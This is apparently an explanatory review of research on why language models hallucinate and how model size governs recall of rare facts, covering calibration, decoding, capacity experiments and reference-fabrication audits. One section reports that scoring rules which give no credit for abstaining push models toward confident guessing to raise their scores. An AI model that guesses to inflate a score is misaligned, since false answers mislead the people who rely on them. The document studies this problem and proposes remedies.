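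The bound allows a badly calibrated model to make fewer errors. Miao and Kearns used this to cut hallucinations by up to 40%, repeating as little as 5% of the training examples to make models overconfident in true statements. But miscalibration doesn't always help. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one document, worsens calibration and increases hallucinations.

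Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. They show that, under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model with a positive innovation rate will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone doesn't eliminate the errors. Their proof keeps the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but a capable model can infer many other facts, so it isn't always guessing when it says something new.

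A model can also avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the trivial example of a system that answers using a database and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of their work, argues that false answers are not inevitable, even though accuracy will never reach 100% at any model size because some questions have no available answer.

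### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that standard tests discourage models from declining to answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests the group reviewed in 2025 gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers choose data and training methods partly by these scores, so they end up with models that guess.

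Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. Both rates also fell for the other three models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four.

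Their proposed remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. For example, if a wrong answer costs three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. When the question stated the rule, a version of the safeguard improved the average score of all four models, even with no penalty for errors. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

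These incentives affect how often a model guesses, not how much it has learned. Two models that lack the same rare facts have the same accuracy on rare facts, apart from lucky guesses, but the one that guesses gives more false answers than the one that declines to answer.

### How choosing the most probable answer amplifies a bias

A model's output depends on how a program turns its probabilities into text. Sampling picks answers in proportion to their probabilities, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 55% to a common wrong answer and 45% to the rare correct one. If someone asks the question 100 times, sampling gives about 45 correct answers and greedy decoding gives none.

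Developers can also set the temperature below 1, which makes the most likely option even more likely to be sampled. At a temperature of 0.1, the 55% becomes 88%.

Greedy decoding isn't a mistake. For a calibrated model, it gives the most correct answers overall, and Kalai and colleagues show that a best guess maximises the expected score under right-or-wrong grading. The cost is that the remaining errors all point the same way. Imagine 1,000 questions on which a calibrated model gives the more common answer 55% and the rarer one 45%, so that the common answer is correct for 550 of them:

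| | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 495 | 450 |
| – common answer given, rare one correct | 247.5 | 450 |
| – rare answer given, common one correct | 247.5 | 0 |
| Override share | 50% | 100% |

The model's probabilities are the same in both columns, but greedy decoding produces fewer errors and doubles the override share. A high override share therefore doesn't by itself show that training has exaggerated how common an answer is. Comparing the model's probabilities with the frequencies in the data would be a better test.

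### Falsehoods that the text repeats

All the arguments so far depend on the training text being correct. If 60% of the documents that date an event repeat the same wrong year, the loss is lowest when the model assigns that year a probability of 60%, and greedy decoding then outputs it every time. A larger model can match the 60% more closely, but that doesn't make its answer more accurate.

If the wrong year appears mainly in forum posts and the right one in encyclopedias, a model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can learn both patterns, and its answer will depend on which kind the question resembles. Later training can also change which answer the model favours. According to Kalai and colleagues, it reduces some errors of this kind, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Such errors result directly from how often claims appear in the training data.

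### The same objective with different text

Two models with the same loss may not have learned the same thing. Zhang, Li and Wu showed this by fine-tuning models on 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for lions. One set of texts stated each fact directly in ten wordings, while the other referred to the answer only indirectly. An indirect text about a real fact might list London as red, Paris as green and Rome as blue, and say that the capital of France is green. All three cities appear alongside France, so word co-occurrence alone doesn't reveal the capital.

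The training objective was the same for both sets. The table shows accuracy after training on the direct text and then on the indirect text. A two-step question combines two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

| Model | Simple questions | Multiple choice | Two-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3, 8 billion | 100% → 100% | 58.2% → 98.8% | 38.8% → 92.5% |
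| LLaMA 3, 70 billion | 100% → 97.5% | 42.5% → 100% | 35.0% → 91.2% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 100% → 95.0% | 53.1% → 98.8% | 36.2% → 81.2% |

Models trained on the direct text could answer simple questions but did much worse at using the facts. They were also about as likely to produce the city's name after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". They had learned that the words occur together without learning the relation between them. Learning the co-occurrence was enough to minimize the loss on the direct text, and Zhang, Li and Wu argue that this blocked further learning because almost no loss remained to drive it.

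They tested that explanation by resetting the upper two-thirds of the network's layers, where most of the word associations seemed to be, then training the network again on the same direct text. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3% for the smaller LLaMA model and from 42.5% to 67.3% for the larger one. Because the text hadn't changed, the improvement can't have come from new information.

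Zhang, Li and Wu write that the tendency to learn co-occurrence "seems independent of model size". The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from two sizes of LLaMA, and they trained the larger one by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. They also studied fine-tuning, not pretraining, and did not vary how often each fact appeared. Their stronger result is that rewording the text made a large difference at both sizes without any change to the training objective.

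### What remains of the fixed-property claim

Separating a rare case from a common one improves a model's likelihood only slightly. The model can still learn the difference when the text distinguishes them, and how soon it does so depends on its capacity, the amount of training and the wording of the text. The bias toward the common case is therefore not a fixed property of the training objective. For facts that the text states clearly, larger models should make fewer frequency-driven errors, provided they train for long enough.

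The claim is more accurate for facts that the text omits or gets wrong. In those cases the common answer can be the best prediction, and adding parameters won't change that. As larger models learn the facts in the text, these cases should make up more of the remaining errors, which could raise the override share.

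## Controlled training runs: how size decides which rare facts are learned

When researchers train models of different sizes on the same text, the larger ones consistently learn rarer facts, at least up to a few billion parameters. A small model may also fail to learn a fact that it has plenty of room to store, which a simple limit on storage wouldn't predict.

### Facts that appear once per pass

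In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models only on facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, written as short strings. Each fact in this database has a subject, a relation and an object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. The five models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token). The three datasets held about 6.5 million facts (1% of the graph), 65 million and 556 million.

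Each fact appears once per pass through the data, so the number of passes is also the number of times a model is trained on it. To test a model, Hron and colleagues gave it a subject and a relation, and counted the object it answered with as a hallucination if the training data didn't list that object for that subject and relation.

On a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer-trained models hallucinated less. It took at least 20 passes to get close to the lowest rate for a given size. On the smallest dataset, the largest and longest-trained model was still wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had trained on. That figure is for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1. With greedy decoding, the rate fell to about 1.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from random sampling and not from missing knowledge. (Greedy decoding has a cost: when a question has several correct answers, such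 as the authors of a paper, the model names fewer of them.)

Models of the same size, trained for the same number of passes, hallucinated more when trained on 65 million facts than on 6.5 million. With ordinary text, more data usually improves predictions, but most facts in the graph are arbitrary, so learning one rarely helps with another. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* reports a similar effect in synthetic text based on Wikipedia, where recall of specific facts fell as the pool of documents grew.

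A model's size gives a rough estimate of how much it could store. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest model could hold about 3.2 billion bits, or 495 bits for each fact in the smallest dataset, 49 in the middle one and 6 in the full graph. An arbitrary date of birth takes about 15 bits. The smallest model had room for only about 1 bit per fact even in the smallest dataset, so a capacity limit could explain its errors. The largest model had ample room for that dataset, so the errors it made after one or two passes more likely came from too few exposures.

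Hron and colleagues also asked about subjects left out of training. No model's hallucination rate on these facts fell below 50%, as expected from the lower bound for unseen facts, and very long training made the rate worse. Larger models' remaining errors on the training facts were also harder to detect. Separate detectors trained to pick out wrong answers had a worse trade-off between missed errors and false alarms when they judged larger models.

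Within each dataset, all facts appeared equally often, so this study can't show which facts a model fails to learn when it lacks the capacity for all of them. The datasets also contained no other text to take up that capacity.

### A threshold in model size and data share

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* introduces that competition. The researchers invented biographies with five attributes (birth date, birth city, university, major and employer) and mixed them with FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. They trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

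The table shows results for a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people. Each figure is an average of three runs. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

| Biographies' share of the text | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The model learned almost nothing about these people when the share was below about 25%. Model size had a similar threshold. When the researchers fixed the share and increased the model's size from 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then quickly rose above 60%. This critical size was larger when the share was smaller.

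Limited storage capacity can't explain the failures. The five attributes take about 46 bits per person, so storing them for 320,000 people takes about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store 140 million bits.

Too little repetition can't explain them either. With biographies making up 20% of the training data, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. In the knowledge-graph study, 20 passes were nearly enough, but those models were trained on nothing else.

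Even longer training might eventually teach the model these facts, but the amount needed would be nearly impossible in practice. As the researchers lowered the share from 80%, the training needed for 40% accuracy at first grew in proportion to 1/share and then grew much faster. At a share of 25%, it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares predicted.

### The knapsack argument

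The researchers compare a model to someone packing a knapsack, who should choose the items with the most value for the space they take up. The model's space is its storage in bits, and the marginal value is how much each extra bit reduces the test loss, the average loss on new text.

For an arbitrary fact, the marginal value of a bit is the fact's frequency, because each stored bit of the answer saves one bit of loss whenever the fact comes up. For web text, it falls as the model grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns. If *M* is the model's capacity and the loss on web text follows the usual scaling law,

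loss = *C* + *A* · *M*^(−α)

then an extra bit spent on web text saves α*A* · *M*^(−α−1). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency is higher than that, so the threshold frequency follows a power law:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1)

The researchers measured α at about 0.283 on FineWeb-Edu, so making a model ten times larger should lower the threshold by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19.

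Suppose using one more bit of capacity for web text lowers a small model's loss by 100 bits per billion tokens. The table compares this reduction with the value of storing three facts that occur at different frequencies.

| Use of one bit of storage | Loss saved per billion tokens (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Fact that appears every 5 million tokens | 200 |
| Fact that appears every 50 million tokens | 20 |
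| Fact that appears every 500 million tokens | 2 |
| Web text, small model | 100 |
| Web text, model ten times larger | 5.2 |
| Web text, model 100 times larger | 0.27 |

The small model does best if it stores the first fact and uses the rest of its capacity for web text. The model ten times larger should also store the second fact, and the one 100 times larger should store all three. Longer training on the same mixture doesn't change any of these values, because it repeats the competing text as well as the facts. This could be why 3,000 exposures made no difference.

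The threshold was sharp in the experiment because all the biographies were equally frequent and became worth learning at the same point. Facts on the web vary widely in frequency, so average accuracy can rise smoothly with size even if each fact has its own threshold.

To test the power law, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, each appearing at a different frequency, and made them 1% of the training text. For each model size, they went down the groups from the most frequent and recorded the threshold frequency at which accuracy first fell below 80%. The exponent was 1.152, fairly close to the predicted 1.283, so a tenfold increase in size lowered the threshold by a factor of about 14 in these runs.

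It also follows that a model can learn more facts if its developer removes some from the training data. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies, which made up 20% of its training data, scored 0.4%. When the researchers kept that share but used only half of the people, each biography appeared twice as often and accuracy rose to 37.5%. That score appears to count all 1.28 million people, which would mean that the model learned about three-quarters of the biographies it saw. With 62.5% of the people, accuracy was only 1.2%.

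The evidence from released models is less precise. For Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, the researchers measured how many Wikipedia page views a PopQA subject needed for a model to reach 60% accuracy on it. This threshold generally fell as model size increased within each family, but the rate differed between families. The researchers also fitted one line to 30 models and used it to estimate GPT-4's size at 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

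### A similar cut-off from compression theory

Pan and colleagues derived a similar threshold by treating a language model as a program that compresses text. Such a program saves the most space by storing frequent patterns first. They assumed that a fact's frequency falls as a power of its rank, where the most common fact has rank 1. The best model of a given capacity then learns facts down to a cut-off rank proportional to that capacity, and little or nothing about rarer ones.

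Under this theory, a model with ten times the capacity learns facts ten times further down the frequency ranking. Pan and colleagues estimated from loss curves that the frequency of knowledge in FineWeb-Edu falls as rank to the power of between −1.35 and −1.5, which would make facts ten times further down 22 to 32 times rarer. The knapsack experiment gave a factor of 14, and its theory gave 19. These factors are reasonably close for such different methods, and in every case the frequency threshold falls faster than model size grows.

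Pan and colleagues trained models on synthetic biographies in which the number of times each person appeared followed a power law. As models grew, the loss fell first on the most frequent quarter of the data and later on the rest. A model with 7.2 million parameters consistently failed on facts that appeared fewer than 508 times, however many passes it made over the data. When they made all the people equally frequent, the loss barely moved until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply.

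When models learn common facts before rare ones, the accuracy gap between the two can widen with model size before it closes. A comparison of two or three sizes can therefore show the gap growing or shrinking, depending on the sizes chosen.

### Capacity, interference and retention

The knapsack argument describes the best use of limited storage, but training adjusts parameters one batch at a time and may not find it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied both the result of training and the process that leads to it. (They are a different group from the Huang, Yan and colleagues who replicated the overshadowing experiment.) Their account covers limited capacity, interference from common tasks, and the retention of rare tasks.

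They first examined capacity in a simple network that learned 32 prediction tasks at once. Each task depends on several features, and the network's width limits how many it can keep. They proved that the loss is lowest when the network keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's importance within that task.

Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A feature's utility is its importance times the frequency of its task. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all of them for the common task, and one with room for five also begins to learn the rare task. The smaller network could represent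 the rare task's best feature, but the common task's fourth feature has higher utility. Trained networks followed the predicted order, and training for up to ten times as long didn't improve the result.

Interference occurs during training because every batch of common examples changes parameters that the rare task also uses. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of these changes depends on how much of the common tasks the network has yet to learn. A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely. After that, common examples hardly change its parameters, so it keeps what it has learned from rare examples. In a narrow network, common examples keep overwriting what the network has learned from rare ones.

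To look for interference in language models, Huang and colleagues inserted 100 examples of a new task into every hundredth batch of ordinary text. In a group of neurons involved in the task, they measured the cosine similarity between the direction in which ordinary text pushed the parameters and the direction that would improve the task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.09 in a model with 20 million parameters, and less than 0.0001 with a spread of 0.02 in a model with 1 billion parameters.

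This fits the theory but doesn't prove that interference caused the small model to fail. A positive similarity would help the task on average, so any harm must come from variation around that average. Random directions also overlap less in larger networks simply because those networks have more dimensions.

The evidence on retention is stronger because the runs being compared differed only in the timing of the examples. Each run included either one example of the task in every batch or a larger group at longer intervals, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The total number of examples was the same, but the models learned the task less well when the gaps were long. A limit on storage alone wouldn't produce this difference between runs of the same size. In the simple network, long gaps reduced learning far more at small widths. A narrow network learned some of the rare task from each group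 of examples and lost nearly all of it before the next group, while a wide one kept enough to improve further each time.

Mentions of a rare fact on the web are usually very far apart, so retaining the fact between mentions probably matters a great deal. Gottesman and colleagues found that their model kept learning and forgetting facts throughout training on Wikipedia. This is consistent with new text partly overwriting old facts, although their analysis of forgetting did not compare model sizes.

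Huang and colleagues also tested the overall effect of size in OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added examples of two invented tasks that used 100 randomly chosen tokens. One task was to compare two tokens by a hidden order, and the other was a form of addition. The examples appeared at frequencies from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned both tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones did.

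At the lowest frequency, a full run of about 50,000 batches contained about 5,000 examples of a task. Each task's training set had about 5,000 different examples, so a model saw each one only about once. But these tasks follow rules, and a model that learns the rule can answer questions it has never seen. A model can't work out a person's birthplace this way, so the results are more direct evidence about rare skills than about rare facts.

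### Rarer sequences that need fewer presentations

Larger models store more and need fewer repetitions to memorize something. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* that part of the ability to memorize with fewer repetitions comes from practice. They trained models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law. The sequences had no structure, so a model could learn them only by memorizing them. They counted a sequence as memorized when the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly.

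The rarer a sequence was, the fewer presentations it needed. For the sequence of rank *k*,

presentations needed ∝ *k*^(−α)

where α was about 0.7 in models with 12 layers and 0.85 in models with one. With α at 0.7, a sequence that is ten times rarer needs about a fifth as many presentations. Because it appears only a tenth as often, the model still takes about twice as long to learn it.

Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorization, meaning that memorizing the common sequences first makes a model better at memorizing in general. To test this, they replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

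For a given design, the exponent relating the number of presentations to rank was the same at every model size. In larger models the pattern continued to rarer sequences before it stopped, so they could learn sequences that smaller models could not. This is some evidence that a large model can learn a fact from very few mentions. However, fast learning didn't stop the models from forgetting the original sequences almost completely after the switch to new data.

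### How many bits a parameter holds

The capacity explanation depends on how much a model can store, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates at 2 bits per parameter, based on training with invented biographies of up to 20 million people. One person's attributes take about 47 bits, so a well-trained model with 1 billion parameters could store the attributes of about 40 million people. Storing each parameter in 8 bits didn't reduce the capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

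Other text in the training data can greatly reduce this capacity. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold. More repetition recovered most of the loss, with the reduction shrinking to threefold at 300 exposures and 1.3-fold at 1,000. In the data-mixing study, by contrast, 3,000 exposures at a share of 20% weren't enough. Under the knapsack argument, a possible reason is that junk contains little worth storing, while educational web pages contain a lot.

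Putting a special token at the start of the useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold. The facts and their frequency were the same, so how much a model learns about rare facts also depends on whether it can recognize the text that contains them. A web address at the top of a page might work similarly.

In October 2026, *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* updated the estimate with a stricter test. The researchers looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorize every fact in a set. They used up to 40,000 exposures per fact and tuned the training much more carefully than earlier studies had. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, they measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.

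Their main claim seems to imply a much larger capacity, but when the researchers counted all the parameters, the capacity was again close to 2 bits per parameter. The width that a model needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so a small increase in width allowed many more facts. But each new entity also added a row to the model's embedding table. For the largest set, the table had about 316,000 parameters, or 99% of the total, and the rest of the network had only 4,617. Their experiments don't show whether the logarithmic growth would hold with a table of fixed size.

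Other estimates range from 0.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Nguyen and colleagues found 0.5 to 1 for their random sequences, and a 2025 study cited by Li found 3.6, also for random sequences. The estimates probably differ more because of the amount of training, the type of data and the definition of "memorized" than because of any disagreement about the linear trend.

Li also cites a 2024 estimate that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata with 100 passes. The October 2026 study argues that the measurements behind this estimate used too few passes and too little tuning. The number could be lower with better training, or much higher if the model were trained on ordinary web text, where the same facts compete with everything else.

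### From small runs to models trained on the web

These runs confirm the main predictions of the capacity explanation. Larger models trained on the same text learn more rare facts, and they generally learn the more frequent ones first. Adding new facts without adding parameters leads to more errors once the model runs short of capacity.

The runs also show that a small model can fail to learn a fact even when it has room to store it, because learning other text reduces the loss more or keeps overwriting what the model learned about that fact. Likelihood training and limited capacity are therefore not fully separate causes. The training objective ranks facts by how much they reduce the loss, and capacity determines how far down the ranking a model gets.

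None of these experiments tested whether a common answer displaces a rare one. In the synthetic biographies, for example, the researchers drew every birth city at random from the same list, so no city was the usual answer. The results show that accuracy on rare facts rises with size, but they don't directly contradict reports that larger models overshadow rare conditions more.

There is some evidence that the effect of size also holds for natural text. All five *Neurograf v1* models trained on the same 131 billion tokens, and after an early phase the differences between sizes were much larger than the gains from further training. A larger model learned facts that a smaller one didn't learn from more of the same text.

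Developers can partly make up for a model's smaller size by presenting facts more often. In *AFCS* (2026), extra training on 20 billion tokens of synthetic text written around individual facts raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA from 23.1% to 29.8%, slightly above the 29.2% that a 32-billion-parameter model scored without it. The same kind of training raised the larger model to 37.2%, so size still helped when both models had the extra text.

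The exact thresholds are unlikely to hold for larger models. The 7.2-million-parameter model needed 508 appearances to learn a fact. If that number fell 14-fold with each tenfold increase in size, a model with 720 million parameters would need two or three appearances, and one with 7.2 billion would need less than one. No model can learn an arbitrary fact that never appears, so the power law must stop holding before that size. Whether a large model learns a very rare fact may depend less on storage than on how much it can learn from one or two mentions and how long it retains what it learned.

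The synthetic runs provide the least evidence about that situation, because their rare facts usually appeared dozens or thousands of times, in clean sentences with the same few templates. A rare fact on the web may appear only twice, in unusual wording and billions of tokens apart. Nguyen and colleagues' result with a single presentation suggests that a model can learn a fact from so few appearances, but the retention experiments suggest that a small model would soon lose it.

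## Recall of scholarly references in 38 models

Scholarly references are a convenient test of what released models know about obscure things, because public databases list most papers and their citation counts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for references on 24 topics. Recall improved with model size and with the amount of research on the topic. They combined the two in a formula, which implies that the gap in recall between large and small topics, in percentage points, first widens and then closes as models grow. The formula also assumes that the gap in log-odds stays constant, which they did not measure.

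### Ten references per topic

The topics come in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The education group, for example, starts with "education", which has 5.9 million works in the database OpenAlex, and ends with "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32. The 38 models include some twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each had to list ten relevant references per topic. After removing duplicate references, Smith and colleagues had 8,829 to score.

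An automatic service called SourceVerify searched several databases for each reference and compared the details. The title and the identifier each count for 25%, the authors for 20%, and the year and the journal or publisher for 15% each. The score adds the weights of the correct details, subtracts those of the contradicted ones, and divides the result by the total weight of the details that aren't missing. A reference with the right title, authors and journal, the wrong year and no identifier scores (25 + 20 + 15 − 15) / 75, or 0.6. The language model Kimi K2, itself one of the 38, then rated each paper's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. The quality score is the product of the two numbers.

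Human reviewers checked 288 references and agreed with SourceVerify on 94.4% of ratings. All 17 disagreements were over real papers that the service had failed to confirm, and each of those references contained at least one mistake. The service never rated an invented paper as real. This check matters because the lead author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify. The agreement figures exclude his ratings, and the reference data for the open models are public.

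### The fitted formula

The formula is

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 · log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

where *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The paper calls *P* simply the parameter count, but the coefficients make sense only in billions. With *P* in single parameters, a 1-billion-parameter model would score above 0.999 even on the smallest topic, and the real one averaged 0.08.

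Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 dense models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Dense models use every parameter for every token. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic size adds 18%.

If the quality score is treated as the probability of being right, the expression in parentheses is its log-odds. Ten times as many parameters adds 1.48 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.4, and ten times as many works adds 0.46, which multiplies them by 1.6. To score 0.5, a 70-billion-parameter model needs a topic with about 220,000 works, while a 405-billion-parameter model needs only about 780.

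Individual models can be far from the curve. For a topic of average size on the logarithmic scale, about 38,000 works, the formula predicts 0.15 for an 8-billion-parameter model. At that size, Llama 3.1 averaged 0.32 across all topics and Qwen3 averaged 0.05. The formula also predicts a rise from 0.41 to 0.69 between 70 and 405 billion parameters, but Llama 3.1's average rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, although a fine-tuned version of the largest model reached 0.70. The slope for size partly reflects differences between families, so it isn't a reliable way to predict the effect of enlarging one particular model.

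### The same pair of models in three studies

Two other audits of references support the effect of size. The clearest comparison is between Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters and had a quality score of 0.21, and Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion and scored 0.61. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and both use 17 billion.

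Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and checked them against three databases. The check failed to confirm 49% of Scout's references and 34% of Maverick's. These rates overstate how often the models invented references, because most of the unconfirmed references narrowly missed the threshold for a match, and nearly all of the near misses in a validation sample were real papers. With a looser threshold, the rates fall to 18% and 12%, so Maverick, the larger model, still does better.

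Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages and asked models to supply it. Scout named a real paper with a working identifier in 2% of its responses, and Maverick did so in 37%. The smallest model did worst for every developer with several sizes in the test. In the Qwen3 family, the share of responses naming a real paper with a working identifier rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion.

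Maverick's advantage over Scout in all three studies suggests that a model's total parameters matter for recall, not just the ones it uses at a time. That makes sense if facts are spread across the whole network. But the two models may also differ in training, and size isn't the only thing that changes between releases. Naser found a higher rate of unconfirmed references in Claude Haiku 4.5 (57%) than in its predecessor, Haiku 3.5 (49%).

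### A gap that widens and then closes

The scores in the table are calculated from the formula, not measured. They cover climate change, which has 1.2 million works, and the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works.

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 | 7 | 2.11 |
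| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 22 | 2.11 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 44 | 2.11 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 47 | 2.11 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.91 | 0.56 | 35 | 2.11 |
| 50 trillion | 0.99 | 0.92 | 7 | 2.11 |

The gap peaks at 48 points, at about 210 billion parameters. It is equally small for the smallest and largest models, because the smallest recalls almost nothing about either topic and the largest recalls almost everything about both.

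Whether the gap between the large and small topics grows or shrinks depends on which model sizes one compares, as with Pan and colleagues' frequency cut-off. The gap more than doubles between 8 and 405 billion parameters, although the score on the small topic rises at every step. It narrows between 405 billion and 50 trillion parameters, where the small topic gains 57 points and the large one gains 18.

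### The constant gap in log-odds

The last column never changes because the formula doesn't allow it to. Subtracting the log-odds for one topic from those for the other cancels the term for model size and leaves

0.46 · (log₁₀ 1,222,665 − log₁₀ 32) = 2.11

The formula would need an interaction term, such as *d* · log₁₀ *P* · log₁₀ *S*, to let the gap depend on model size. A positive *d* would mean that topic size matters more in larger models, and a negative *d* would mean that it matters less. Smith and colleagues don't report fitting such a term. Their result is good evidence that both variables matter, but it doesn't show whether larger models depend less on frequency.

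The rank correlation between topic size and quality was positive in 37 of the 38 models, with a median of 0.55, so larger topics were easier for models of nearly every size. But the correlation was −0.04 for Grok 3 and 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters and the highest average score, 0.85.

Smith and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's result to a ceiling effect, in which topic size can make little difference because nearly every reference is already correct. That may be part of the explanation, but for a dense model of that size the formula predicts scores from 0.56 to 0.94 across the topics, a range wide enough to produce a visible correlation. A ceiling is even less convincing as an explanation for Grok 3, which averaged 0.69. Perhaps topic size matters less in the strongest models. On the two topics in the table, though, DeepSeek scored 0.90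 and 0.43, a gap of 2.5 in log-odds, which is larger than the formula predicts. These figures are all weak evidence because there were only ten references per topic.

### Signal and noise

The formula's shape comes from an idea about how networks store facts. A network has far more concepts to represent than it has dimensions (independent directions in its internal state), so it stores them in overlapping directions. Researchers call this superposition. The argument then goes as follows:

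1. When the model retrieves one concept, it also picks up a little of every concept whose direction overlaps with it. The concept's own contribution is the signal and the rest is noise.
2. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*. That is 3.2% for 1,000 dimensions and 1.6% for 4,000, so a larger model has less noise.
3. Training on a concept more often strengthens its signal.
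4. The model recalls the concept when the signal exceeds the noise. What matters is the ratio of the two, and the logarithm of a ratio turns the effects of size and frequency into a sum.
5. An S-shaped curve converts that sum into a score between 0 and 1.

On this account, a small model may have stored a rare reference but fail to retrieve it because the signal is too weak. Larger models would recall rarer concepts because there is less noise.

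The second step has the best support. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct many features of different frequencies. When the network kept only the most common features, as in the capacity experiments with a frequency cut-off, its errors depended on how quickly frequency fell with rank. When it kept all the features in overlapping directions, its loss was roughly proportional to 1/width for a wide range of frequency distributions. Four families of open language models behaved like the second case. The small network also tended to give common features longer vectors, which fits the idea that they have a stronger signal.

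The reduction in noise is modest. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate from that work that the number of parameters grows as width to the power of 2.52. By that estimate, a model with ten times the parameters is about 2.5 times as wide, and the typical overlap is 37% smaller. Width may understate the available space, since deeper networks probably also store more.

Smith and colleagues present the account as motivation for the formula, not a derivation of it. They can't measure the signal, the noise or the exponents separately, and they chose the S-shaped curve in the last step for convenience. Other accounts could produce a similar curve, including the knapsack argument, in which each fact has its own threshold.

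Comparing the slopes within three families, 0.22 to 0.24, with a theoretical reference value of 0.41 doesn't show how models divide up their parameters. The paper interprets the difference as consistent with models using about half their parameters for things other than facts. But the slopes are rises in the quality score per tenfold increase in size, while 0.41 is an exponent for the fraction of facts recalled, and the constant connecting the two is unknown.

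### How often others cite the recalled papers

A heavily cited paper appears in many reference lists, so its details should appear more often in a model's training data. If frequency drives recall, small models should correctly recall mostly heavily cited papers, and larger models should also recall less cited ones.

Smith and colleagues compared the citation counts of correct references from ten dense models, using at least 50 references per model. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model and 589 for its fine-tuned version. Across the ten models, the median fell by about 55% for each tenfold increase in size.

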